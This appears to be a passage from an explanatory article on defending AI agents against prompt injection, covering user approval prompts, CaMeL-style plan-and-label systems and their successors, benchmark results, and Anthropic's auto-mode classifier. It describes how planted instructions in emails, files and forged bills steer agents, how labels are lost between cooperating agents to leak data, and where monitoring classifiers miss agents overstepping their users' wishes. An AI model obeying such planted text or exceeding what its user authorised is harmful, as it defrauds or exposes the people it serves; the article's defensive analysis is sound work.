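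Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research company, to do coding work with an agent. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in the session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user would. They also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which might have made them more careful.

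Other studies point the same way:

- Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved some kinds of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents did so more often than those who didn't.
- In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them.
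- *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. User review contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had let the software approve actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. A prompt to run a setup script looks routine, for example, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

Better prompts do help. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge requests from an agent, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays:

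| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| The action, the user's restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from organising it is uncertain, because only 20 people used each display and the margin of error includes no effect. Even with the best display, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, although judging requests was their only job and half the requests were unsafe. A clerk who sees one bad refund among several hundred good ones would probably do worse.

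The shop should therefore ask its clerk for approval rarely, and show who gets the refund, for which order, and what the customer's email says. A simulation of tired users in *Approve What, Exactly?* suggested that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones cover the actions that matter. The paper's designs needed an average of 0.75 prompts per ordinary task, which seems tolerable for a clerk with ten tasks but much less so for one with several hundred.

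### CaMeL: deciding on the actions before reading the email

A different approach is to keep the customer's email away from the model that decides what to do. Willison proposed a version of this in 2023 with two models, one that plans and one that reads. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, developed the idea into a working system. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts. In the shop, it would work roughly like this:

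1. The clerk asks the assistant to tell a customer where their parcel is. A planning model receives this request and descriptions of the tools, but not the email.
2. The planning model writes a short program: read the email, find the order number in it, look up the order, and send the status to the customer.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When it needs the order number, it gives the email to a second model. This quarantined model has no tools and can only return a value.
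4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with the people who may read it. Anything computed from labelled values inherits their labels, much as report.csv inherited its ancestry.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code examines the values and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

Suppose the email also says to mark the order as refunded. The quarantined model may well be fooled, but the program has no refund step and the model can't add one. An attacker could still get the quarantined model to return a neighbour's order number. The interpreter would then look up that order, whose label allows only the neighbour and the shop to read it, and the policy would block it from being sent to the attacker.

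The clerk's usual request, "Please answer this customer," is difficult to handle because nobody can plan an answer to an email without knowing what it says. The planning model would have to write a program with a branch for each possibility, including one for refunds, and the email would determine which branch the interpreter takes. An attacker can therefore write an email that steers the program into the refund branch, but not into any action that the plan leaves out.

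### What CaMeL costs

*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, tested an adapted version of CaMeL on AgentDojo, the public test of prompt injection mentioned earlier. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, which is the strongest result for CaMeL's security. But the adapted version completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw's own system completed 59 and let a few attacks through.

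In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) separated the effects of CaMeL's fixed plan from those of its policies by running it on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with the policies on and off. They also compared CaMeL with their own agent, RANDORI.

| System | Model | Ordinary tasks completed, of 48 | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 32 | 1 of 240 |
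| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 18 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 | 0 of 357 |
| RANDORI | GPT-5.2 | 36 | 2 of 432 |
| RANDORI | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 | 0 of 432 |

With the fixed plan but no policies, only 5 of 622 attacks succeeded, partly because in about two thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool that a plan for that task would never use. A plan to summarise recent payments, for instance, contains no step that sends money. Turning on the policies stopped the remaining attacks but nearly halved the number of completed tasks.

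Two of the attacks show why the plan isn't enough on its own, even if these results make the policies look hardly worthwhile. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. The planning model wrote a program that went through the instructions one at a time, with a branch for every tool. The program complied with CaMeL's design but let whoever had written the file control the tools. The attacks in AgentDojo weren't designed to target CaMeL, and an attacker who knew about the fixed plan would concentrate on tasks like this one.

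RANDORI gets more done because its planning model can approve certain uses of untrusted data before it has seen any. If the user asks it to pay a bill, the plan can allow the amount and recipient to come from the bill. Both successful attacks on RANDORI exploited this by replacing the bill with a false one. No system of labels can prevent this, because the user did ask the agent to pay whatever amount and recipient the file listed.

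With only 16 tasks, most of the completion rates have margins of error of over 20 percentage points, so the gap between RANDORI and CaMeL without policies may be due to chance.

### CaMeL's successors

Researchers have since found gaps in CaMeL and extended it. Garby and colleagues point out that it adds labels only in the parts of a program that run. Suppose a program starts by noting that a customer is rich and changes the note only if the account balance is low. When the balance is high, the change never runs, so the note keeps its original public label even though it now shows that the balance isn't low. RANDORI uses an interpreter with machine-checked proofs that its label tracking prevents this kind of leak, except where the plan has approved the use of untrusted data.

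CaMeLoT checks the planning model's program before any of it runs. If a shop's policy requires a clerk to approve any large refund, CaMeLoT can find a path through the program that reaches the refund without approval, and return that path to the model so it can repair the program. This avoids running a program that would fail at the last step. Because the check covers paths that may never occur, it also blocks some safe programs.

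*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a more serious problem when several CaMeL agents work together. One agent read a database containing a planted instruction and passed the result to a coordinator. The coordinator included a summary in its request to a third agent, which handled messaging. The third agent treated the entire request as coming from its user and emailed the data to the attacker. Each agent had followed CaMeL's rules, but the label was lost when the text passed between agents. The paper's version, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately and keeps the labels attached.

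The evaluation used 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. In a separate test of industrial tasks, CaMeL reduced task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models. Strict designs may therefore reduce task success less as models get better at writing plans.

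CaMeL is still awkward for some kinds of work, such as operating a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted it to agents that do this. The planning model has no access to the screen, so its plans must cover everything that might appear there. They averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 on AgentDojo.

### Better models, or a boundary outside them?

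People who work on these systems disagree about where the main protection should be. Some think better models and filters can reduce the risk enough to let agents work on their own. Anthropic acted on this view in August 2026, when it began making "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for most individual and team accounts. In this mode, a classifier reviews the agent's riskier actions, and Claude Code asks the user for approval much less often.

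Anthropic's evidence for the classifier is fairly good. In the experiment where testers rejected 13.6% of the dangerous commands, the classifier blocked 89.0%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved, while testers rejected only six that it had allowed, so adding them as a second check would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6%. In a separate test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injections succeeded against any of three current Claude models in auto mode.

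The models themselves account for most of that last result, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded even with the permission checks switched off. Similarly, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that their unprotected GPT-5.5 agents resisted all 949 attacks. The models that needed CaMeL were mainly two older ones, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Strict controls also have a practical drawback, because people switch them off. A control that blocks half of the useful work may not stay in place for long. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and that nearly half of active command-line users have written rules that automatically allow some shell commands.

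Others say the boundary has to be enforced outside the model, by software that an attacker can't prompt. Garby and colleagues argue that inspecting text for attacks is an arms race that guarantees nothing. David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that prompt injection will ever be fully fixed, which also supports this view.

The results above are compatible with this view. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each. If repeated runs of a scenario tend to have the same outcome, the test is closer to 72 attempts than 720, and zero successes would be consistent with a true rate of about 4%. The attackers had also prepared their attacks against an older Claude model. In the same evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's automatic reviewer. A company that changes its model may therefore change its risk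 a great deal. OpenAI has since released a new version of the reviewer. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading too much into GPT-5.5's perfect score, because large tests with adaptive attackers have broken every leading model tested.

Anthropic's classifier also makes mistakes. It still missed 7% of a set of synthetic attacks after Apollo Research, a safety company, helped to strengthen it. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to.

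Specifying the action at stake resolves much of the disagreement. Better models make successful attacks rarer, while limits outside the model reduce the damage from each success. If a better model cuts the success rate of hostile emails from 4% to 0.4%, a thousand of them produce four false refunds instead of 40. At $40 each, those four refunds total $160, which the shop can absorb. But it can't tolerate even one deletion of its order table, so the engineers should remove the permission to delete it rather than rely on a lower success rate.

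The two approaches also overlap. CaMeL needs a capable model to write its plans. Anthropic's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the web pages and files that the agent has read, so an instruction planted in them can't reach it directly. CaMeL isolates its planning model in a similar way. Natanzi and Tang recommend combining fixed controls, more robust models and monitoring, but warn that individual defences rarely combine as expected. For example, a chain of CaMeL agents leaked a database although each agent was secure alone.

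Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The advice is sensible if users review carefully, but in Anthropic's experiment fewer than one tester in seven noticed a clearly dangerous command. The shop would be safer if the assistant's account couldn't make such changes at all. If the assistant must make them, a delay during which the engineers can undo the change would protect the shop even when the person who approved it wasn't paying attention.
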